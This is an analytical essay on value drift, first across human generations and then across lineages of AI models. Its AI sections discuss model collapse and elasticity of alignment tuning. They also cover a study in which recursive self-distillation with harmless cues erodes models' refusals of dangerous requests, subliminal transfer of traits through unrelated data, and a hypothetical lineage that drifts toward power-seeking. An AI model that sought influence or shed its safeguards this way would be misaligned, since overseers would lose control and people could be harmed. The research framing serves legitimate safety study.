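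For many people, then, the effects of a few years of childhood teaching lasted a lifetime. Inborn motives did not undo them in 50 years of peace and growing prosperity. The next generation was much less antisemitic, but the surveys can't separate the effect of inborn sympathy from that of new teaching. After 1945 the occupying powers and then German governments taught the opposite doctrine, and open antisemitism became shameful. The recovery was also incomplete. In towns where Nazi schooling had worked best, even people born after 1975 were more antisemitic than the town's voting record before 1914 would predict.

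Comparing towns gives a cleaner measure of the pull. If people everywhere have the same inborn motives, the drift equation implies that a difference between two towns shrinks by the fraction *a* each generation, wherever the fixed point is. Voigtländer and Voth report in *Hatred transformed* that towns where mobs attacked Jews around 1350, during the Black Death, were still more antisemitic than other towns in the 1920s and 1930s. Over the roughly 22 generations in between, a pull of 0.2 would have left less than 1% of the original difference, and a pull of 0.05 about a third. So either the pull on this attitude was very weak or something local kept renewing the hatred. Inborn hostility toward people classed as enemies may have helped renew it.

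### East Germans' views of the state

From 1945 to 1990, East Germans lived under a communist system in which the state ran the economy and redistributed much of its income. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005), in *Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, used a large household survey to study how this had affected their opinions. Respondents said whether the state or private parties should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. In 1997 East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to choose the state. The gap was widest among older people, who had lived under communism longest, so a regional difference that predates communism probably does not explain it.

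The gap narrowed between 1997 and 2002, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would close in one to two generations. Answers from 2017, added in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar, 2023), make that estimate look too fast. The gap on support for the sick had shrunk by only 1.5 points in 15 years, to 9.8 points, and at that rate would take another 98 years to close. The gap would take 144 years to close on support for the old and 208 years on support for people who need care. Only opinions about the unemployed were on course to converge soon, by about 2025.

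Among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years, the views of east and west Germans did not converge significantly after 2002. Most of the later narrowing came from younger people replacing older ones. Even Germans born in the 1990s were more likely to favour the state if their parents had lived in East Germany, though the difference was statistically significant on only two of the five questions. Being born in the east made no difference in itself, which suggests they learned the attitude at home.

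The very long forecasts assume that the gap closes by the same number of points each year. If the gap instead shrinks by a constant fraction, as in the drift equation, the figures for the sick imply that it halves every 73 years, a pull of about 0.22 per generation. The true value could be very different, since a change of 1.5 points is too small to distinguish from chance. And 0.22 would overstate the inborn part of the pull, because Germans in east and west have shared a government, a welfare system and national media since 1990, all of which should bring their opinions together.

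Inborn motives probably did little either to hold values in place or to change them in this case. Nobody is born with an opinion about who should fund sick pay, and sympathy for the sick is compatible with either answer. Self-interest explains part of the gap, since unemployment was higher in the east, but much of it remains after adjusting for that. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, quoted in NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, say the rest could be due to indoctrination or "simply due to becoming used to an intrusive public sector".

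In the kibbutz, a taught value conflicted with an inborn reaction more often than in either German case. Parents who left a crying baby with a watchwoman felt that reaction the same night and again the next. Germans who had learned at school to despise Jews seldom met any after 1945, because so few lived in the country, so they rarely saw pain that might have weakened the lesson. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they fit Byrnes's theory, in which an innate drive corrects a value only by producing a fresh feeling each time the value causes harm. If that is right, a cruel doctrine is least likely to be corrected when the people who hold it don't see its victims.

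### Slavery and the widening circle of concern

Slavery lasted far longer than any of these experiments. The laws of Hammurabi regulated it in Babylon in about 1750 BC, and it was still legal in much of the world in 1800. Britain abolished it in most of its empire in 1833, and Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish it in 1888. If sympathy had pulled people away from slavery with a strength of even 0.02 per generation, and nothing had pushed the other way, about 94% of the original departure would have disappeared before abolition began. Instead, slavery persisted for thousands of years and then became illegal across whole continents in about a century, whereas an inherited error would have faded gradually. Slave owners in every generation profited from slavery and so had reason to defend it, and a steady push of that kind can hold values away from their fixed point for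 as long as it continues.

Such changes could mean that innate drives hold values in place only loosely. The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Plastic Are Values?* (2015), calls human preferences "surprisingly plastic", relying on examples from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Chilli peppers contain a chemical that activates a pain channel in mammals, yet about a quarter of the world's adults eat them regularly. Children come to like the burn without anyone forcing them, because they want to be like the people they admire. In one experiment, people who had watched someone else take electric shocks calmly had lower and steadier heart rates when they were shocked themselves. Hanson concludes that people in future could learn to enjoy most of what their world requires of them, though he thinks there are probably limits. He has also questioned why people who worry about value drift focus on AI,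 when human culture can already produce such a wide range of values.

The shock experiment suggests that teaching can weaken an inborn signal as well as outweigh it. But every child who learns to love chilli starts out disliking it, and if a society stopped serving it, the next generation would find it painful again. Inborn motives can therefore anchor values even if teaching changes them within a lifetime, because each child starts with them afresh. This only works if somebody eventually stops teaching the acquired taste. Hanson has since become more worried about where culture is going, and writes in *Old Folks See Culture Change* that cultures are changing very fast and that no one seems to be choosing the changes or checking the results.

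Alternatively, motives may stay fixed while circumstances change what those motives lead people to value. Foragers own little and survive by sharing, and they have generally been more egalitarian than farmers. Farming made land and forced labour valuable, and slavery became common. Industrial economies depend on trade, science and educated workers, and have mostly rejected both slavery and inherited rank. In the drift equation, *g* would then depend on how people live. Values could move far even with a strong pull, and they would move back if the old conditions returned.

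The idea that circumstances shape a society's values explains why many countries gave up slavery in the same century. It doesn't explain as well why societies in similar circumstances have different values. Vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in southern China for centuries, though their climates and crops are fairly similar. It also doesn't fully explain when values change, since many historians think the British slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it in 1807. Circumstances probably make some values much easier to sustain than others, without determining which ones a society adopts or when.

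Slave-owning societies already condemned kidnapping, theft and cruelty, at least when the victims were their own members. Abolition extended these rules to protect enslaved people, without requiring anyone to invent new virtues. Inborn motives may therefore hold the content of morality fairly steady without fixing whom it protects.

Some conservative thinkers argue that inborn motives also keep moral concern from extending much further than it already has. In their view, evolution gave people a morality for cooperating within their group and competing with other groups, so concern for outsiders goes against human nature. If they are right, moral progress has depended on overriding some inborn motives, and it will slip whenever people stop doing so.

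Buchanan and Powell (2018), in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, reject this. They think evolution gave people a capacity for both inclusion and exclusion, and that the environment determines which one develops. In the chapter *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Inclusivist Moral Progress*, they compare this to how water fleas develop. Some species grow spines and a helmet, but only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so growing it is worthwhile only when there is danger. Buchanan and Powell argue that people similarly become tribal when they grow up with signs that outsiders are a threat, such as violence, disease or competition for scarce food. In safe and prosperous conditions, people can extend moral standing to all human beings, and even to some animals.

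On this account, inclusive morality is a "luxury good". People can lose it if harsh conditions return, or if enough of them believe they have. This fits the German surveys reasonably well, because children in the 1930s heard constantly that Jews were a danger to them, and children born after 1950 grew up in safety. But adding belief to the theory makes it hard to test. Almost any outbreak of hatred comes with a belief that someone is dangerous, and the belief may be a result of the hatred. A fair test would measure how much danger people were really in and check whether that predicts which societies turn on outsiders.

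If Buchanan and Powell are right, inborn motives can hold human values steady in at least two positions, one when people are safe and one when they are in danger. A society that frightened its children could then move far from humane values without working against any inborn motive.

### When people can edit the anchor

Throughout this history, people could change almost everything about a child's upbringing but not the motives the child was born with. A kibbutz could have children sleep apart from their parents, and a dictator could rewrite the schoolbooks, but the next baby would still cry for its parents. Even forced sterilisation, which Nazi Germany practised, works too slowly to have changed those motives much. Their constancy matters as much as their strength, because even a weak motive that nobody can alter has a large effect over a thousand years.

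Genetic engineering could end this protection. People already pay for drugs such as Ozempic to reduce one innate drive, hunger. The effect stops when the patient stops taking the drug, and the patient's children have ordinary appetites. But a change to an embryo's genes would pass to that person's descendants, and nothing would tend to reverse it. In the drift equation, *g* would no longer be fixed. If each generation moved it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, it would typically be about 5 units from its starting point after 100 generations, three times the spread that copying errors produced around a fixed *g* when the pull was 0.2. A stronger pull would not help, because it would only make values follow *g* more closely.

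The changes could be sensible and voluntary. Parents might reasonably want children who could not become psychopaths, or who found it harder to see outsiders as less than human. Each generation could think carefully about its own changes and be satisfied with them, yet after many such steps people might hold values that those who made the first change would have found repellent. Advanced AI could speed this up by working out the biology. An AI that always served people's current wishes could also speed it up, by helping each altered generation make whatever changes it now wanted.

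People might also correct a few obvious faults and then stop. Most parents today would refuse an edit that made their children care less about one another. But earlier edits will have shaped the motives of the people who decide on later ones, so today's reluctance does little to guarantee that they will stop.

For now, the main obstacle to changing inborn human motives through gene editing is practical. Compassion, like political ideology, probably depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, and nobody can yet safely edit thousands of places in an embryo's genome. Drugs and brain implants that change what people want may well arrive sooner, but their direct effects would not be inherited.

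## What an AI lineage copies and what it learns afresh

Developers make a language model in several steps, and the previous model affects only some of them. If an AI lineage has an anchor, the anchor must come from a step that the previous model doesn't affect.

### Where each influence comes from

A new model's first weights are random numbers that don't depend on its predecessor. They can't be an anchor, though, because they don't favour any values.

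The network's design and learning rule have more lasting effects because they help set the model's prior. Engineers tend to keep most of both from one model to the next, so they are the closest thing a model has to genes. On Byrnes's account, a brain's reward function makes a friend's pain unpleasant, but the pretraining rule rewards only accurate prediction, whether the sentence is cruel or kind.

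Models also increasingly help with this engineering. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI speeds up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9. But this work passes on little of a model's character.

The successor also learns directly from human writing. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a disclosure required by EU law, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). The sources include web pages, software code, licensed collections and physical texts that the company acquired.

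Text written by earlier models is the most direct way for values to pass down a lineage. Anthropic used such text to train Opus 5, some of it from models it has not released commercially. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also lists synthetic data from other models, and Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the training section of the card for version 5.2 that November. Anthropic does not say in either document what proportion of the training text models wrote, so outsiders can't tell whether it was 1% or half.

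In post-training, both people and models can supply the examples and grades. Anthropic has crowd workers choose between answers and try to provoke unsafe behaviour, and it may train on chats that users rate or agree to share. These people have inborn motives, which can influence each new model afresh. When an earlier model writes the examples or grades the answers, whatever values it has can influence the new model too.

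Anthropic also trains its models toward the values in a written constitution. The wording stays the same until someone changes it, so a new model can learn the principles from the text rather than from the previous model. But someone has to interpret the principles, and if the previous model judges which answers count as honest, the new model learns its interpretation of honesty.

### Starting afresh or continuing from old weights

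A developer can pretrain a successor from random weights or continue training its predecessor. A model made the second way inherits everything in the old weights, including habits that nobody has noticed, as if a child were born with all its parent's memories and opinions and learned only what was new. Any fault remains unless the new training happens to correct it.

A successor pretrained from scratch inherits a fault only if the fault shows up in something the previous model wrote, graded or designed. Starting over makes the developers rebuild the model's values and lets the human record influence them again, but it doesn't guarantee that those values will be good.

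Leading developers still seem to train their main models from scratch. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". OpenAI made the same statement in its 2026 summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2. Anthropic answered "not applicable" when asked which models Opus 5 depends on. However, OpenAI's disclosures also cover later releases of each model, some of which may continue from existing weights.

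Less is known about other companies. *GPAI Training Transparency*, AIAL's tracker of these disclosures, lists models that should have a public summary but for which AIAL could not find one. Several are from Google, including Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Starting afresh from human text may also matter less for a model's values than the amount of that text suggests. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, but it comes last and directly targets the model's character. A predecessor that wrote only one word in a thousand of the training data could still strongly influence its successor's conduct if those words included most of the examples of how an assistant should behave.

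### Human writing as an outside source

The strongest objection to the claim that AI successors lack an anchor is that they are still trained on human writing. Suppose a model has come to treat suffering as unimportant. Its successor, if pretrained afresh, will still learn from millions of letters, novels, complaints and arguments by people to whom suffering mattered. Those people's inborn motives influenced what they wrote, and the previous model had no part in it. On this view, innate human drives anchor AI lineages indirectly, through human writing.

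In one respect, the written record is better protected than genes, because the text of a book printed in 1900 can be copied exactly for as long as anyone keeps it. A developer who discovered that a lineage had gone wrong five models ago could discard all five and train a new model on the same texts, whereas no human society can raise a generation without influence from the previous one.

AI agents can pass on more of what they learn when they can go back to earlier records. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, agents played small games with hidden rules in chains of eight. Each agent played once and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. When agents wrote their notes from only the previous note and their own game, the chain ended up performing about as well as a single agent with full memory had after four games. When they could also read the records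 of all earlier games, the chains recovered 70–82% of the lost performance in the games where the loss was largest, without writing longer notes.

So most of the loss came from summarising summaries. A successor is in a similar position if it learns about human values only from its predecessor's answers, but not if it reads the human record. The analogy is limited because each game had one set of rules to discover, while human writers disagree about values.

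### How much human text a lineage needs

Researchers have mostly studied this question to prevent model collapse, in which models trained on one another's output get steadily worse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of building a lineage in which every model starts from random weights. One method trained each model only on its predecessor's text, and the other trained each model on the original text plus everything earlier models had written.

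The researchers trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the earlier data, the models got worse at predicting the original stories from one generation to the next, and some late output was barely coherent. When the output was added to the earlier data, later models did as well as the first or better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment tested whether a lineage stays close to a fixed outside source, but not whether it stays close to people.

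Gerstgrasser and colleagues also studied a much simpler kind of model, which fits a straight-line relationship to its data. They proved that if each generation's data replace the previous generation's, the expected error after *n* generations is *n* times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, the expected error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times that of the first model. The *n*th batch makes up only 1/*n* of the data, so its random errors shift the model only 1/*n* as much as they would if it were the only batch, and the squares of these shrinking shifts add up to a finite total.

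The same formula shows that accumulation is not an anchor, because it does not pull a lineage back towards the values in the original text. Suppose a lineage has moved three units from those values. The whole pile now averages three, and the next batch of model-written text will centre on three as well. The next model therefore stays at three, apart from a small random error. Accumulation makes each generation's change smaller than the last, but it does not undo earlier changes.

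If the human share of the training text is instead held constant at a fifth, and a model's values are the average of those in its training text, the lineage follows the drift equation with a pull of 0.2. Whether the share stays constant matters most when errors lean in one direction. The table shows how far a lineage moves if every model's text leans one unit further in that direction than the model's own values.

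| Training text for each new model | 10th model | 100th model | 1,000th model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's text | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| Original human text plus all model-written text so far | 1.9 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| One-fifth human text, the rest from the previous model | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Accumulation limits drift better at first, because human text still makes up much of the training data, but the lineage never stops drifting. If the human share stays constant, the drift stops at four units, and the lineage returns to the human average if the lean disappears. Real models don't just average their training text, so only the pattern is informative, not the exact numbers.

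Later work also favours keeping a large amount of human data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating data can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone, because synthetic data come to dominate the training set. It also reports that mixing the latest model's output with real data avoids collapse if the synthetic share is small. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites research in which adding new real data every round prevented collapse.

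All these studies measured how well models matched their original data, but a model can match the data well on average and still lose something rare. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, accumulation preserved broad features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. A moral concern that few writers express could disappear from a lineage in the same way, even while its models still predicted ordinary text well.

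### Why human writing may be a weak anchor

What people write depends on their inborn motives and on what their elders taught them. The written record includes slave owners' defences of slavery and Nazi schoolbooks, along with the work of people who opposed slavery and Nazism. A model trained on all of it learns human values that generations of teaching have already shaped. If a culture's values drift, its new writing will reflect the change, and so will models trained on that writing.

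Developers could avoid this by freezing the library, but a frozen library, like any anchor, would resist improvements as well as errors. Most surviving text from before 1800, for example, comes from societies that accepted slavery or had only begun to question it.

Models are also writing a growing part of the record. Text from before 2022 contains very little chatbot output, but a useful model has to know about later events. Anthropic's web crawler collected pages for Opus 5 between March 2024 and July 2026, when chatbots were widely used. Removing pages that models wrote would solve only part of the problem, because a person who has discussed a moral question with a chatbot may repeat its opinion in their own words. No filter could reliably recognise that as the previous model's influence.

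The most serious doubt is whether reading about a motive gives a model anything like the motive. To predict human text well, a model must be able to continue a torturer's memoir as readily as a nurse's, so it learns how both compassionate and contemptuous people talk and act. It may understand compassion and contempt without having either, as a novelist can understand a murderer without wanting to kill anyone. If post-training only makes a model more likely to portray some characters than others, then the range of possible values comes from human writing, and post-training determines which ones the model expresses.

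A child's inborn reactions continue throughout its upbringing, whereas a model usually processes most of its training text before post-training begins. Human text can continue to pull on a model's values within its lifetime only if the text's effect on the weights persists and works against later training.

### Whether tuned models return to their pretrained state

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found signs of such an effect, which they call elasticity. In their theory, a model compresses all its training data into a limited space, and the larger body of data dominates. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as later tuning, a little more training should damage the model's fit to the tuning data on the order of 10,000 times as fast as it damages the fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where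 the weaker one stretches further.

In their first experiment, they tuned three models on three sets of examples and saved a copy of each model after every third of the training. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and later copies on earlier copies' answers. Training back toward the original model was easier in all 27 comparisons, measured by how well the copy predicted its new training answers. But the margins were sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in the closest case), and the same result could arise if the earlier copies' answers were more predictable.

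The second experiment came closer to testing whether models are pulled back toward their pretrained state. Ji and colleagues tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, either cheerful film reviews or safe answers to questions, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more good examples behaved better at first, but they got worse faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models being close to their pretrained state by that point. Both the fast decline and the later slowdown were stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

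These results do not show that tuned models drift back by themselves. In the second experiment, the new examples were gloomy or unsafe, so they pushed the models in the direction they moved. A cleaner test would use further training unrelated to the behaviour being tested. Ji and colleagues cite earlier findings that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safe behaviour, and these findings fit their theory better. But the theory treats all the data as learned together, whereas real models learn in stages and often forget what they learned first. The models tested were also small, with at most 13 billion weights.

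*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual training examples. It proposes that reversion comes mainly from examples whose answers differ sharply from what the tuned model would predict. If so, how strongly the model reverts depends partly on who chooses the data, unlike the strength of an inborn human drive.

Even if elasticity is real, it protects good values no better than bad ones. It could weaken a harmful habit that a model learned from its predecessor, but developers mostly see it weaken the safe behaviour they have just trained in. A pretrained model has learned to imitate people of every kind, so a model that returns to that state won't necessarily behave decently.

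### A chain of models that settled away from human usage

The convergence theorem predicts that a chain of learners will end at their shared prior, wherever it began. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu tested whether something similar happens with language models. They used two 7-billion-weight models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, which had already learned from vast amounts of text. The first generation in each lineage trained on 50,000 short passages of ordinary writing. It then wrote 50,000 of its own, the next generation trained on those, and so on for ten generations.

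Each generation started from the same frozen base model rather than its predecessor's weights, and only text passed from one generation to the next. Every model therefore began with the same biases, as babies with identical genes would. The researchers ran each version of the experiment five times.

The language became simpler and more uniform. In the LLaMA-2 lineages, the share of regular forms in a test set of English verbs rose from 62% to 87%. Rare irregular verbs changed first. Models were writing "wringed" by the third generation, while common forms such as "went" remained until the tenth. The number of different words the models used fell by half, from about 28,000 to 14,000. Rhetorical questions were among the first constructions to disappear, and plain statements with a subject, verb and object lasted longest.

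The researchers also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When the chain began with artificially regular text, the score fell from 0.52 to 0.33. The gap between the two scores thus shrank from 0.11 to 0.02. The drift equation would give that change with a pull of about 0.16, although a score that rises and then falls fits the equation only loosely. The five runs that began with ordinary text also became more alike, all ending between 0.29 and 0.33. Mistral finished at 0.34.

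This is good evidence that a lineage of language models can converge to a stable point. But the experiment measured the structure of language, not values, so it can't show whether a lineage that began with cruel or kind text would also converge.

The chain settled further from ordinary human usage than it began, even though the base models had learned from human writing once, before the chain started. In large collections of human text, the researchers measured 61% regular verb forms and a consistency score of 0.43, close to the chain's starting point. Over the generations, the biases of the learning process built up, as did the effects of how the models wrote. When the researchers changed a setting that makes a model favour its likeliest words, the final share of regular verbs ranged from 81% to 92%.

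Selecting the training text could make a lineage settle in a different state. In some lineages, a larger model scored every passage on whether a reader could answer questions about it, whether it contradicted itself and whether a summary preserved its meaning. The researchers kept the best 70%. The consistency score in these lineages was 0.48 in the tenth generation, and the vocabulary stayed near 23,000 words. Discarding 30% at random made no detectable difference. An outside standard can therefore counteract a lineage's tendencies if someone applies it in every generation.

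### Values that a model's situation keeps rewarding

The values a lineage settles on could also depend on what its models need to get things done. A future model that designs its own successors might care about many things, including human welfare, building tools and gaining influence. If it copied its values imperfectly, each successor would understand "human welfare" slightly differently, and nothing in the successor's work would correct the change. But a successor that had lost interest in tools or influence would soon find that both help with almost any task, and would learn to seek them again.

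Suppose every value has a 5% chance of disappearing in each generation. A value that never comes back has only an 8% chance of surviving 50 generations. If successors that lack a value have a 50% chance of relearning it from their situation, it will be present about 91% of the time, however long the lineage runs. Such a lineage would eventually settle at a stable point different from the human one, with most models seeking power and ability, even if nobody had intended this and the first model had been kind.

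The designer might notice the change and stop it. It might also mistake the change for moral progress of the kind people see in the abolition of slavery. Some values could also disappear because the model didn't think of them while planning its successor, just as a person writing a theory of the good life can easily leave out fun, even if they spend much of their free time pursuing it.

The same reasoning seems to apply to people, since ambition is useful in nearly every society and compassion often isn't. Compassion has survived anyway, perhaps because each generation can develop it afresh. Successors in an AI lineage could likewise recover a lost concern for people by reading human writing. If each successor had even a 5% chance of recovering it, the concern would be present half the time in the long run. If the chance were 50%, the concern would be as durable as the wish for influence.

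The danger is therefore greatest for a lineage that has stopped learning from people. Developers could gradually create one by replacing human text with model-written text, and human grades with automatic checks of whether a task succeeded. Those checks would keep rewarding whatever helps a model finish its tasks, while the training would contain less and less information about why people wanted those tasks done.

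## What happens when models are trained on their own output

People most fear that an AI lineage's conduct will get worse with each round of training, although no single round looks harmful. In the closest experiment so far, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026, *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*) started with two language models that refused dangerous requests. They repeatedly trained each model on its own answers to 20 requests, adding only a harmless remark. By the end, the models answered nearly every dangerous request in a standard test.

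### One model as teacher and student

The training method is recursive self-distillation, in which one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a request plus some extra text, called the cue, while the student receives only the request. After each update, the updated model fills both roles.

At each word, let *S* be the probabilities the student gives to every possible next word, and *T* the probabilities the teacher gives. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which adds up the mismatch over the whole answer:

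loss = sum over words of KL(*S* ‖ *T*)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(*S*/*T*) weighted by *S*. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Each update treats *T* as fixed, so the student moves toward the teacher. The student writes the answer in this version, but in another the teacher writes it with the cue in view, and the loss is KL(*T* ‖ *S*).

### From refusing to complying

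The two models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B, have about 14 billion weights each. The 20 training requests concerned weapons, violence, crime, hacking and self-harm. Before training, Qwen3 declined nearly all of them outright. Phi-4 more often offered something safe instead, such as how to protect one's own passwords, though one or two of its answers partly complied with the request.

Two of the cues were "Excellent" and "I like Owls". Neither encouraged harm, and adding them to a request at the start left the models as safe as before or safer. The researchers also used "Do not help with my request" as a control.

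They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe questions that included none of the 20 training requests. When the cue was "Excellent" and the teacher wrote the answers, the share of questions the model answered rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4. With the owl cue, Phi-4 answered up to 89%. The effect was smaller when the student wrote the answers, with the models answering 47–57% of the questions under "Excellent". The control cue did not make the models less safe.

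Scores on school mathematics and on following precise instructions held up throughout, so a developer who checked only the models' abilities would have noticed nothing wrong.

The headline figures show the models' safety at its worst, not where it would have settled. With enough training, the models began to produce gibberish, such as endless repetitions of the cue. Abdel Sadek and colleagues excluded any stage at which more than 5% of answers were broken, then reported the remaining stage with the worst combined safety scores. Gong and colleagues warn against confusing this kind of collapse with a loss of safety, and the 5% limit guards against that.

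### Why small changes added up

In one check, the researchers trained the original models directly on the teacher's first 20 answers, which were safe. In another, they kept the original model as the teacher in every round. Compliance did not rise in either check, but only when each altered model became the teacher for the next round.

Some invented numbers show why that could matter. Suppose a model complies with 1% of dangerous requests, and the cue multiplies its odds of complying by 1.1. If the teacher never changes, neither does the student's target, so the student ends at about 1.1% however long it trains. If the teacher changes along with the student, every round multiplies the odds by 1.1 again, which in the drift equation is a steady push with no opposing pull. The model then complies with 54% of dangerous requests after 50 rounds and more than 99% after 100.

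Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a similar explanation. They found that the altered models differed from the originals mainly in the first few words of an answer. Earlier research had found that safety training also mostly affects those first words. A model that has written "I'm sorry, but" will usually go on to refuse, so a small change in how an answer begins can greatly change the rest.

This leaves a puzzle, because the cues did not raise compliance at the start. Perhaps they first made answers less like a stock refusal, and the answers became unsafe only later. The researchers present their account as a hypothesis and do not know which cues will have the effect.

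The permanent-teacher runs and the control cue also involved further training, but they did not weaken refusals. This is evidence against the possibility that further training of any kind weakens refusals, which Ji and colleagues' work on elasticity might suggest.

### Friendly users and harmless questions

Real users say more than "Excellent", so the researchers also had a smaller model play a user, either an enthusiastic learner or someone who valued practical usefulness. They told it to accept refusals in both roles. Qwen3's compliance rose from 31% to as much as 55% when the simulated user praised each answer, and reached 64% when the user instead stated a preference beforehand, such as a liking for clear explanations.

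Both versions are less neutral than they seem. The user who gave praise had to be positive about everything, so kept praising the answers after they became unsafe, when a real person might have objected. A stated preference for clear explanations may also slightly favour explaining over refusing.

The researchers then varied the training requests by mixing in harmless ones, such as how many days are in a leap year. The table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench when the cue was "Excellent" and the teacher wrote the answers.

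| Training requests | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31% | 26% |
| 20 harmful | 97% | 94% |
| 10 harmful, 10 harmless | 84% | 94% |
| 5 harmful, 15 harmless | 72% | 90% |
| Harmless only, selected as most likely to raise compliance | 83% | 70% |
| Harmless only, selected as least likely to raise compliance | 28% | 55% |

In early trials, training models only on randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause the problem. To find harmless requests that did, the researchers used a model they had already made unsafe to help estimate how far training on each candidate would push the model toward unsafe answers. Their success shows that innocent-looking data can cause the problem, but not that this is likely to happen by accident.

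In the bottom row, Phi-4's compliance doubled after training on the requests that the method had rated safest, which makes the accident seem more likely, at least for that model. This result is hard to reconcile with the early trials, and it suggests that a set of requests can be safe for one model but not for another.

In most of these runs, someone reading the training answers would have noticed the decline in safety. The models wrote new answers in every round, so once they became less safe, they were training on unsafe text. The text probably looked innocent throughout only in the runs that used just harmless requests, and these runs best match the feared case.

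### What a refusal rate leaves out

A model can stop refusing dangerous requests without changing in other ways. The experiment did not test whether the altered models lied more, would harm anyone without being asked, or still judged the requests to be wrong.

Counting refusals also doesn't measure how harmful the answers are. When asked for a guide to killing a polar bear, the altered Qwen3 wrote a heroic fantasy involving a longbow and a wolf-skull helmet. A second benchmark, StrongREJECT, scores harmfulness, and its results were sometimes milder. The Qwen3 model trained on 5 harmful and 15 harmless requests answered 72% of SORRY-Bench questions but scored 18% for harmfulness on StrongREJECT, up from 11% before training. The two benchmarks use different questions and judges, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

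A high refusal rate is no proof of good values either, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

The models were also small compared with the leading ones of late 2026. Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, the damage grew with size, and the largest model's compliance rose by 64 percentage points. Smaller models complied more at the start, so they had less room to get worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also think that larger models respond more strongly to a cue, so the process has more to amplify. If so, leading models could be more vulnerable, but their developers may also have trained them to refuse more robustly. Nobody has published the same test on them.

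### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up a trait from text unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded answers containing anything else, trained a copy of the original model on the rest, and asked the copy for its favourite animal. In one setting, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 9% to 50%.

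This can happen because a model uses the same weights for many things. A change to the weights that makes it favour wolves also slightly changes which numbers it produces. Training a student model with the same starting weights on those numbers can change its weights in a similar way, so it comes to favour wolves too. In a model with different starting weights, wolves and numbers are connected differently, so training on the numbers doesn't have this effect.

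The mathematics makes this more exact. Let *d* be the change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let *s* be the student's first small training step. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, show that this step changes the student's squared distance from the teacher by

|*s*|² − 2(*s* · *d*)

The product *s* · *d* is positive when the two changes point partly in the same direction. A small enough step then brings the student closer to the teacher, because halving the step halves *s* · *d* but quarters |*s*|².

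If the student minimizes the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, this product can't be negative, whatever the topic of the training data. Let the matrix *M* describe how each weight affects the outputs on that data. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Md*, so the student's first step is proportional to *M*ᵀ*Md*. The product of this step with *d* is then proportional to |*Md*|², which is zero only if the teacher's change did not affect those outputs.

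According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), the original theorem guarantees only that the first step moves the student toward the teacher. If the teacher has moved far from their shared starting point, later steps may take the student in a different direction. Moving closer to the teacher also does not guarantee that the student acquires any particular trait.

The effect is often weak or fragile. Hatami and colleagues used models that process images, and had the teachers count shapes and write numbers. Their students chose the teacher's favourite animal at most about 10 percentage points more often than students of an unbiased teacher. Nief and colleagues found that the preference for wolves mostly vanished when they removed the standard instructions that had preceded every training example. It also disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, a common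 shortcut that trains only a small add-on. Progressive misalignment does not depend on LoRA, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues observed it when training all the weights.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains why some traits pass from teacher to student and others don't. Telling the teacher model to love an animal has much the same effect as adding one fixed pattern, a steering vector, to its internal activity. The student learns a similar pattern from the numbers the teacher generates. For frogs and rabbits, the pattern did not change the original model's preferences, and students did not come to prefer those animals.

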